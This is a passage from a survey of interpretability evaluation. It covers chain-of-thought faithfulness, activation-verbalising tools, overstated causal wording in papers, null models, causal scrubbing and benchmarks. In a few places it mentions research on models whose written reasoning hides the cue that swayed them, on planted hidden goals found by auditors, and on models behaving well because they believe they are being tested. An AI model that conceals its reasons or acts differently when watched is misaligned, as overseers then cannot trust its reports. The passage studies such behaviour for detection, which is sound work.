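To test whether the text influenced the answer, an experimenter can cut the reasoning short, insert an error into it, or replace it with dots, and then have the model answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues argued that if the answer stays the same, the reasoning was added after the fact. By this measure, reasoning became less faithful as models grew beyond 13 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that conclusion. As its title suggests, a capable model may get the right answer with or without the text. An unchanged answer shows that the text wasn't necessary, but the text may still have had an influence when it was there, just as an ablated head may have had an effect that a backup head then replaced.

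Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to reasoning that did not mention the cue. They replaced the reasoning with three dots and left the cue in the prompt. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one small model it changed up to 60 percent.

They also separated the cue's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning, by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs. The probabilities here are invented:

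| Prompt | Reasoning copied from | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | Run without the cue | 0.10 |
| With the cue | Run without the cue | 0.25 |
| Without the cue | Run with the cue | 0.30 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the effect through the reasoning is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. In the real experiment with the professor's opinion, the effect through the reasoning differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The opinion changed the models' answers by changing their written reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentioned the professor.

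Reasoning like this passes the test for influence but is incomplete. An alteration test can't detect what is missing, because it changes only what is in the text.

### Tasks that require writing

Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. In a transformer, an attention head can read what earlier layers computed at earlier positions, but not what later layers computed there. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A calculation that takes more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore pass some results through the text.

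Following a professor's suggestion or picking a show from the top of a list takes no calculation, so the low rates in the hint experiment may be weak evidence about long proofs or difficult code. An experimenter can check whether a task needs written steps by asking the model for an immediate answer. If the model fails without the steps and succeeds with them, they contributed something necessary, though they may still omit other influences on the answer.

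Even on ordinary prompts, a model's written reasoning seems to help an outside reader predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to the prompt would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the transcript included reasoning and 0.81 when Qwen had answered without any. The two sets of behaviours differed, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

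### Turning activations into prose

The other kind of sentence comes from a language model that takes activations as input, such as an activation oracle, which answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. These oracles can answer new questions, such as whether the network represents the user as Russian, but the question itself may suggest the answer. In one evaluation reported in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

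A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and predicts the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖² and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

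1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the source text and described what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The descriptions read like reports of thoughts partly because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate another model's guesses about thoughts. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), encourages the stronger reading with its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

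*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false sentence can contain that information. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the topic, then unrelated false claims. The wrong chronicle's name still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history.

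### Baselines that use only the input

A description is useful for understanding the network only if it contains something that a reader couldn't get from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for this, using questions such as which currency a country uses. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

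| What the describing model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer's activations, after training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the input text, without such training | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage. In a second baseline, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This baseline matched the trained method on most tasks, so the trained method could have succeeded just by recovering the input.

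Li and colleagues then trained the target model, but not the describing model, on facts about invented people. The trained method identified a person's country 72 percent of the time when the country fitted the name, but only 3 percent of the time after they shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue. When they instead trained only the describing model on the facts, it named the right favourite food 45 percent of the time, which means it was presenting information from its own training as if it came from the target model.

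Newer tools do somewhat better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. Qwen was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader wouldn't have needed the descriptions.

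Training for longer doesn't reliably help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions revealed less about how Qwen had solved maths problems, even as reconstruction improved.

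Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which a judge rewarded accurate statements. The judge could check statements about the text and its likely continuation, but under its instructions it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, which are the claims an auditor needs the tool for.

### Descriptions without causes

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions help to explain behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such edits, along with plausible edits that had little effect, and asked Opus to predict which group each edit belonged to. Opus did no better with access to an activation oracle, a natural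 language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than it did by reading the transcript alone.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. A reader who finds "parameter names suggest a range" near a wrong answer has to infer the causal link herself.

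The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find hidden goals that researchers trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such goals stand out because nothing in the prompt explains them, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually one of many things in the prompt.

Researchers can also test descriptions by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, which shows that the edited content can affect the rhyme. But the reconstructor might also produce an effective "mouse" vector from a description that was already wrong before the edit. Repeating the edit on descriptions known to be false would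 show how often that happens.

The simplest way to test a claim like "because of the date" is to change the date and sample new answers. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with several such edits, costs one to two dollars. It is harder to test a claim that a model behaved well because it believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when they made prompts more realistic, descriptions mentioned testing less often, or no more often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks would give the same result. To distinguish this from a belief about being tested, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to think are real, and realistic prompts that it has good reason to think are tests.

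## How papers word their findings and how readers take them

The title, abstract and caption that usually accompany a heatmap or circuit diagram can turn what the picture suggests into an explicit claim. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application in which a language model writes captions for heatmaps and attribution graphs. For a prompt about the capital of France, the heatmap gave the word "of" an average score of 0.15. The language model wrote that "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the answer was "Paris". An automatic check marked this claim as verified because 0.15 was above a threshold of 0.08, although a score for one word can't show that it connected two others.

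### Claims in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues measured how often researchers word a finding more strongly than their method allows. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, dated 2021 to 2026, and gave each claim two places on the causal ladder. One was for the method, with probing on the first level, for example, and ablation, patching and steering on the second. The other was for the wording:

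- First level: "is decodable from", "predicts", "activates on"
- Second level: "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for"
- Third level: "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit"

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher level than its method. One claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method level. Of the other 185, 53.5 percent had a gap (95 percent interval 44 to 63 percent), and 12.4 percent had a gap of two levels. These are the typical steps:

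| What the researchers did | How they worded the result | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a probe that predicts a property | The model "encodes" the property | 2 |
| Found a feature that is active on a topic | The model "represents" the topic | 2 |
| Looked at where a head attends | The head "performs" a function | 2 |
| Patched some parts and changed the answer | These parts are "the circuit" | 1 |
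| Steered with a vector and changed the output | The vector "controls" a concept | 1 |
| Ablated a part and lowered performance | The part is "necessary" | 1 |

Circuit papers had the highest rate, with a gap in 64% of a paper's claims on average, compared with 35% in applied papers, though these averages come from only 16 circuit papers and 7 applied papers. Applied papers mostly report how well a system works, which they can do without words like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues cite the work by Kramár, Engels and colleagues on Gemini's misuse probes as a model of careful wording, with claims such as "probes fail to generalise".

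The rate of strong wording was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3 percent) as elsewhere (52.9 percent), so lack of space doesn't explain it. Writers sometimes use strong wording even when they have a more careful word. One paper based on causal tracing and editing says both that parts of the model "store" facts and that they "mediate" factual predictions, and only the second claim matches the method. Strong wording can also accompany a solid result. Another paper reports fully reverse-engineering an algorithm, and several other groups have replicated its findings.

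The share of claims with a gap is much less certain than the interval of 44 to 63 percent suggests, because the interval accounts only for which papers were in the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims with human oversight, and of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction. Seven language models then scored all the claims again. Their agreement on the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent depending on the model. Even Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9 percent of them when it worked from a fixed prompt.

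The gap rate also depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. When Joshi and colleagues dropped 12 gaps that rested only on "the" or on a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47 percent. Their scoring rules put "encodes" on the third level, so a probing result worded this way has a gap of two. But their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a first-level claim, which would leave no gap. They also score "the circuit" as a third-level claim, but explain elsewhere that the step from one circuit to the only circuit is not a matter of levels.

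Joshi and colleagues scored sentences by how a reader could take them, regardless of what the authors meant. They scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" the same whether or not the authors added that other circuits might exist. Joshi and colleagues state that the rate is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

### Unstated assumptions

A causal claim also depends on assumptions that its wording may not reveal. For example, patching supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch doesn't activate a different pathway, as it does in the subspace illusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such assumptions in two audits.

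The first review covered ten deliberately chosen papers, all coded by one person. None had a section setting out its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes, and three more partly did so. The two exceptions were Makelov and colleagues' paper on the subspace illusion and Canby and colleagues' paper on probing interventions, both of which are about how such scores can mislead.

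At least one of Lin and Liu's codes is hard to accept. They record no test that could have counted against the assumptions in the indirect object paper by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. But one of the assumptions they list is that the circuit is complete, and Wang and colleagues tested its completeness and published the gaps they found.

In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and metadata. For 57 percent of the papers, they agreed on how fully the authors disclosed assumptions, a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used scores in place of assumptions. The count of papers that did so was 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one.

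Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. But an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper has, so this adds almost nothing to the first audit. They argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. The low agreement could equally be due to unclear coding rules or to the absence of text beyond the abstracts.

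### From the model to the world

Some researchers in other fields use interpretability tools to draw conclusions about the world outside the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input. SHAP and LIME scores describe a model's predictions, but researchers treated them as evidence about the real outcome in 42.5 percent of the papers, for example by writing that a variable with positive SHAP values has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Suppressor variables are one reason this inference is unsafe.

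The rate was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 percent in the rest. Careful authors or reviewers can therefore avoid the mistake much of the time. Using an accurate model doesn't solve the problem, because models with nearly the same accuracy can give very different explanations, as Wang, Ragodos and colleagues found in simulated data where they knew the true relationships.

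### Chart type and causal conclusions

The design of a chart can affect whether people draw a causal conclusion from it. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6 and relabelled them to fit four topics, such as how often students eat breakfast and their grades. They presented the data as a bar graph of two group averages, a line graph, a scatter plot or a text with the same information as the bar graph. The 136 online participants each saw all four designs, with a different topic for each, and wrote down their conclusions.

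| Design | Trials with a causal conclusion | Average agreement with a causal statement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 39.0% | 71.3 |
| Bar graph | 33.8% | 76.6 |
| Scatter plot | 20.6% | 67.3 |
| Line graph | 18.4% | 68.4 |

The design affected participants' causal judgements but made no significant difference to how far they agreed that the variables were correlated. Everyone who drew a causal conclusion took the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. Two participants wrote about "experiments" when they saw bar graphs, although the researchers had told them that the data came from a survey. But the plausibility of the topic affected agreement with the causal statement much more than the design did.

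A second experiment, with 129 participants and abstract variable names, varied how many groups the data were averaged into. Average agreement with a causal statement was 84.8 for two groups, 83.0 for eight and 63.7 for sixteen. Xiong and colleagues conclude that aggregation makes data look more causal. But agreement that the variables were correlated fell by about as much, from 92.3 to 69.8, so participants may have found the trend harder to see with sixteen groups. When the number of groups was the same, bars looked slightly less causal than lines or dots, which suggests that the bars did not cause the first result.

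Later work doesn't give a simple ranking of charts. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), the data shown in bar and line charts influenced causal judgements more than the data in scatter plots. But each chart type showed a different type of data, which may explain the difference. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) points out that Xiong and colleagues found the illusion in every type of chart, so choosing another type isn't enough to avoid it.

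These experiments used ordinary statistics that didn't justify any causal conclusion. But many arrows in a circuit diagram rest on interventions, and the risk is that readers infer too much from them. The experiments make it plausible that the format affects what readers infer from such diagrams, but they don't show by how much.

### How data scientists read the plots

People trained in machine learning can still misunderstand interpretability plots. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted six problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four participants questioned the jump. One dismissed it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation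 clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Half worked with SHAP plots and half with plots of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature. Every plot had an axis for the score, and only 1.9 to 5.6 percent of participants, depending on the plot, accurately described what the score meant. About half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Many others just repeated the axis title, which may reflect haste as much as confusion.

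The additive model is a useful comparison because its curves add up to its output, so plots of them do not misrepresent the model's structure. Participants read these plots more accurately than SHAP plots, but many still misread them, so a faithful plot is not enough to prevent misunderstanding.

Some participants saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but did not significantly lower their confidence in the explanations or their ratings of whether the model was ready for use. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

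The survey had no group without plots, so it couldn't show whether the plots did more harm than good. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, using data on survivors of the Titanic. Participants with static plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without interpretability tools, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort.

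The researchers attribute the mistakes to people settling for an answer that seems good enough. Suppose people are asked which change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor had died. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it doesn't change the prediction for this passenger, who travelled first class. A plot of the overall effect of age makes the wrong answer easy to accept.

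Unlike in the 2020 survey, experience did not seem to protect participants in this experiment. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts focused on efficiency and caution. Caution may help experts avoid mistakes, but trying to be efficient could also encourage the quick, good-enough answers seen in the Titanic experiment.

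### Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people infer more from a circuit diagram or an attribution graph than the evidence supports. In the closest study, Eidt and Feldhus gave their application to 18 computer science undergraduates. One of its three pages showed an attribution graph with captions written by a language model. Students answered three multiple-choice questions per page, and even the novices got 95 percent right. Many found the main graph overwhelming.

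Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and scores, and suggest that the application made the analyses accessible to novices. But the study had only 18 students, and their scores were nearly perfect, so it was unlikely to detect such a link. It also had no comparison group without the captions. The questions tested whether students understood the displays, not whether they believed that the model had gone through the steps in the graph. A Northeastern University study may add to this evidence, but its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people to describe their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, which is different from testing what they conclude from a diagram.

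Researchers could fairly easily run the missing experiment. They could present the same ablation results as a diagram with arrows, a table or a sentence, and ask people what would happen if someone removed a certain part, or whether the network could do the task without the parts shown. They could then check the answers by removing those parts and running the network.

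## Tests that fit the claim

Even a carefully worded causal claim is of little use unless someone has run a test it could have failed. Each explanation format implies a different claim, so each needs its own test. Earlier sections explained the tests in this table.

| Format | Implied claim | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the input | Each bright region contributed its own share | Delete and insert regions, or vary a suspect region directly |
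| Attention map | The network used information from the bright tokens | Replace only the vector that the head takes from that token |
| Causal tracing map | The network stores the fact at the bright spot | Remove the fact there, and make equally large changes elsewhere |
| Probe score | The network computes with the property | Change the property, check the change with a separate probe, and measure the output |
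| Steering direction | The vector is the network's own variable | Check individual prompts and side effects, and compare with values that occur in normal use |
| Feature label | The feature stands for this concept and no other | Test coverage and exclusivity on new text, then swap the feature's value |
| Circuit diagram | These parts, wired this way, do the task | Ablate single edges, try other versions of the task, and predict mistakes on new prompts |
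| Attribution graph | The original network took these steps | Ablate an intermediate step in the original, or compare the Jacobians |
| Matched algorithm | The network runs this program and no other | Score rival programs, and check the intermediate variables |
| Sentence | The stated reason produced the answer | Change that reason in the prompt and sample new answers |

Many of these tests produce a number that means little unless the researcher knows what it would be if the claim were false. A null model provides that baseline.

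### Null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a language model. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

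The correlations are easy to dismiss because about 50 of every 1,000 directions unrelated to sentiment can be expected to pass that threshold by chance. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove these results. The probe result is harder to dismiss because a random network's activations do contain information about the words.

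Comparing the probe with guessing is therefore the wrong comparison. Méloux and colleagues compare it with probes on random networks instead, using a procedure that works for any format:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits. It could be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness, or the correlation between attribution scores and the real effects of interventions.
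2. Apply the method to the trained network and record T.
3. Create B null networks, apply the whole method afresh to each, and record T every time.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of null networks that scored at least as high as the trained one.

With 20 null networks, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none of them matches the trained network, but 2/21 (0.095) if one does, which is not significant.

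In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues compared sentiment probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 random copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and with only 20 copies, a single one that scores well by chance can make a difference statistically insignificant. Probes for parts of speech remained significant in the middle layers, though the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

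Randomised image classifiers, control tasks for probes and feature labels on random networks all follow the same reasoning. The choice of null determines what a good result means:

| Null | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training made a difference |
| Word vectors kept, all blocks random | The trained blocks add something to the word vectors |
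| One block reinitialised | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Partly trained network | The structure developed later in training |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on the particular neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The method found more than it can fit by chance |

Méloux and colleagues used the second of these nulls to study whether Pythia's activations for place names reveal latitude and longitude. The word vectors alone predicted the coordinates far better than guessing. Passing them through random blocks made the coordinates harder to read, while passing them through the trained blocks made them slightly easier to read. By the final layers, the coordinates were clearly easier to read from the trained model. Comparing it with a fully random network would have been misleading, because that would have attributed to the blocks geographic information that was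 already in the word vectors.

Some nulls are useless for some methods. Rotating the activations doesn't affect what a linear probe can read, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn a direction rotated to match. But a claim that neuron 221 stands for song titles should fail after a rotation. Reinitialising one block has the same problem as ablation, since the block's strange output may disrupt later blocks that would otherwise have worked.

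Méloux and colleagues stress that even a well-chosen null provides only a weak test. Beating it shows that the method would not have found the same thing in a network without the relevant training, but it doesn't rule out other explanations of the trained network. In their minimal example, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit consists of one or both nodes, with any node outside it fixed at 0.

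| Input and intervention | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the interventions in the last two rows single out the circuit with both nodes. If a researcher can't run them, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. They also show that when some explanation fits perfectly, dropping tests can never make the answer more certain, because every explanation that passes the full set of tests also passes the smaller set.

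### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests whether an explanation has left out something important. If an explanation implies that a network treats two inputs alike at some point, then swapping their activations at that point shouldn't affect how well the network does its task.

The network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) makes a good example. Its neurons e and f respond to the first pair of inputs, and g and h to the second. Suppose the hypothesis is that e and f together register only whether a and b differ, and that g and h do the same for c and d. The test goes as follows:

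1. Write the hypothesis as a graph and match each of its nodes to a part of the network. Here "a and b differ" matches e and f, and "c and d differ" matches g and h.
2. Choose a reference input, such as (1, −1, 1, −1), for which the right answer is 1.
3. For each node, randomly choose another input that gives the node the same value, and copy the matching activations from it. For e and f, the input (−1, 1, 1, 1) will do because its first two numbers differ. This changes e from 1 to 0 and f from 0 to 1.
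4. For any part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, copy the activations from any random input.
5. Run the rest of the network, compare the output with the right answer for the reference input, and average over many reference inputs.

In a deeper network, the experimenter repeats the third and fourth steps backwards through the layers until every path reaches the input. The score is

recovery = (scrubbed − shuffled) / (original − shuffled)

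Each term measures performance, usually as the loss. "Shuffled" is the performance when each output is scored against the right answer to some other input.

The hypothesis about both pairs scores 100 percent on accuracy. To test a worse hypothesis, that only a and b matter, the experimenter takes g and h from any input, and accuracy falls to 75 percent. Shuffling the answers gives 62.5 percent, because most answers are 0 and many match by luck. The worse hypothesis therefore recovers 12.5 of the 37.5 points between shuffled and full accuracy, or a third, so it explains some of the performance but leaves out something important.

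Setting a part's activation to zero can hide its importance, and copying in its activation from another input avoids this problem. Suppose a network uses part M₃ whenever part M₂ is inactive. Setting M₂ to zero activates M₃, which compensates, so M₂ looks unimportant. Giving M₂ its value from another input supplies wrong information but keeps M₂ active, so M₃ stays inactive and performance falls.

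The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. For example, under the hypothesis that e and f record the exact values of a and b, the experimenter may now swap activations only between inputs with the same a and b. These swaps change nothing, so the hypothesis scores 100 percent. But it is false, because both neurons are 0 for (1, 1) and for (−1, −1), so their values don't distinguish the two cases. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters will always pass.

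The score is an average, so opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out and hide an error. Researchers can also rewrite the network as a different graph before testing it, as long as the outputs stay the same. This lets them split a part that does two jobs. But it also allows them to replace the network with a lookup table that has the same outputs, and an explanation of the table may have nothing to do with how the network works.

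A low score can be hard to interpret too, because it depends on how the experimenter samples the irrelevant parts. If g and h come from separate inputs, both can be 1, which never happens in normal operation. The network may then output 1 even when a and b are the same. Taking both from the same input avoids this. The two versions test slightly different hypotheses, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one failed.

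### Networks with a known answer

The only sure way to check that a method gives the right answer is to use it on a network whose workings are already known. The XOR network is small enough to write by hand. For larger networks, a compiler called Tracr translates a short program into transformer weights. Miller and colleagues' example with the letter x came from a network compiled with Tracr.

Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, whereas a trained network may have overlapping features and backup parts. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, uses training instead. Each network is trained to behave like a chosen program when activations are swapped, and not to rely on any part outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary transformer, but researchers still know which parts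 belong to the circuit.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests methods on one such network and several ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the activations that carry a given variable. In the original results, the best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate each edge's effect from gradients and those that train a mask. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. In a shared task later that year, entrants improved the circuit scores by combining methods and the variable scores by using non-linear maps.

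Nobody knows the correct circuits or variables for the ordinary models in MIB, so the benchmark scores proposed circuits by faithfulness and proposed variables by interchange interventions. Very different circuits can be equally faithful, and flexible maps can score well on interchange interventions even in random networks. If a method ranks higher with a more flexible map, it may have found the variable in the model, or the map may have computed it. Running each entry on copies of the models with random weights would help to distinguish these cases.

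It is an open question whether methods that succeed on planted networks also succeed on ordinarily trained ones, and there are reasons to doubt it. Methods that look for activations to swap are likely to have an advantage on a network trained to respond correctly to swaps. Such a network also has a single intended circuit, so it is a poor test of whether a method can detect a second one. Karvonen and colleagues also suspect that planted hidden goals are unusually easy to find.

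Failures are more informative than successes. If a method gets the wrong answer on a simple network with a known algorithm, as cross-layer transcoders did on the XOR network, its users need a reason to think it will do better on a large model. Networks with built-in algorithms are also good for checking the tests themselves. Shi and colleagues included two built-in circuits, and both passed all three of their tests. Without that result, a critic could have dismissed the tests as impossible to pass.

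### Rules for reporting

Lin and Liu want researchers to adopt a habit from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally states the assumptions behind the claim. They propose five rules:

- Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
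- For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They also wrote templates for authors to copy when using patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, and probing with ablation. Each template lists typical assumptions, evidence that bears on them, and findings that would refute them. For the indirect object circuit, for example, the authors would state that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the difference between two logits measures the behaviour they care about.

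Joshi and colleagues offer a shorter, seven-item checklist. Suppose a team studies a language model that answers emails for an online shop. A probe on layer 12 predicts with 91 percent accuracy whether the customer is angry. The team then replaces the activation's component along the probe's direction with its average. On 500 emails, the share of replies that contain an apology falls from 64 to 41 percent. Doing the same with a random direction lowers it only to 63 percent. In its first draft, the team writes, "The model represents customer anger in layer 12 and uses it to decide when to apologise."

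| Item on the checklist | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| What was measured | The change in the share of replies with an apology when the direction is held at its average |
| Level of the method | Intervention |
| Level of the claim | Higher, because "represents" and "uses it to decide" describe the model's own mechanism |
| Does the method support the claim? | No, so revise the wording or run more tests |
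| Alternatives not ruled out | The direction may track capital letters or exclamation marks, and other directions may also carry anger |
| What was varied | Three random starts for the probe, and zero instead of the average |
| Where the finding applies | This model, and English emails to this shop |

The corrected version reads: "A direction in layer 12 predicts customer anger. Holding it at its average value lowered the share of replies with an apology from 64 to 41 percent, on 500 English emails to one shop. Doing the same with a random direction lowered the share to 63 percent. The layer 12 direction that predicts anger may partly track capital letters and exclamation marks."

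The corrected version lets readers know what to expect if they repeat the experiment. It also suggests the next test, which is to rewrite the angry emails in lower case without exclamation marks and repeat the intervention. If the effect disappears, the finding was about typography. Lin and Liu's rules would require the team to run such a test or at least explain what its failure would mean, whereas the checklist only requires them to name the alternative.

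The checklist places activation patching on the second level of the causal ladder and interchange interventions on the third, though both copy an activation from one run into another. They differ in whether the experimenter predicts a specific answer. Such a prediction makes the test harder to pass, but it doesn't change the kind of evidence the test provides.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill an assumptions section with boilerplate, and suggest reviewers look for assumptions that some finding could refute. In response to the objection that interpretability is engineering, they limit the rules to papers that use causal language. Neither proposal comes with a trial of whether it changes what researchers test or what readers believe. Joshi and colleagues say the checklist shouldn't discourage exploratory work, and Méloux and colleagues exempt studies meant to generate hypotheses.

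### How much testing is enough

Some leading researchers think the field should judge interpretability mainly by its practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead try to solve problems that matter directly for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measure its progress by experiment. It would do this mainly with proxy tasks, which researchers can measure now and which resemble the eventual goal closely enough that success on them counts as progress. According to Joshi and colleagues, the argument for this approach responds to a real failure, because scores such as reconstruction error and label quality had turned out to be poor evidence of what a model had learned.

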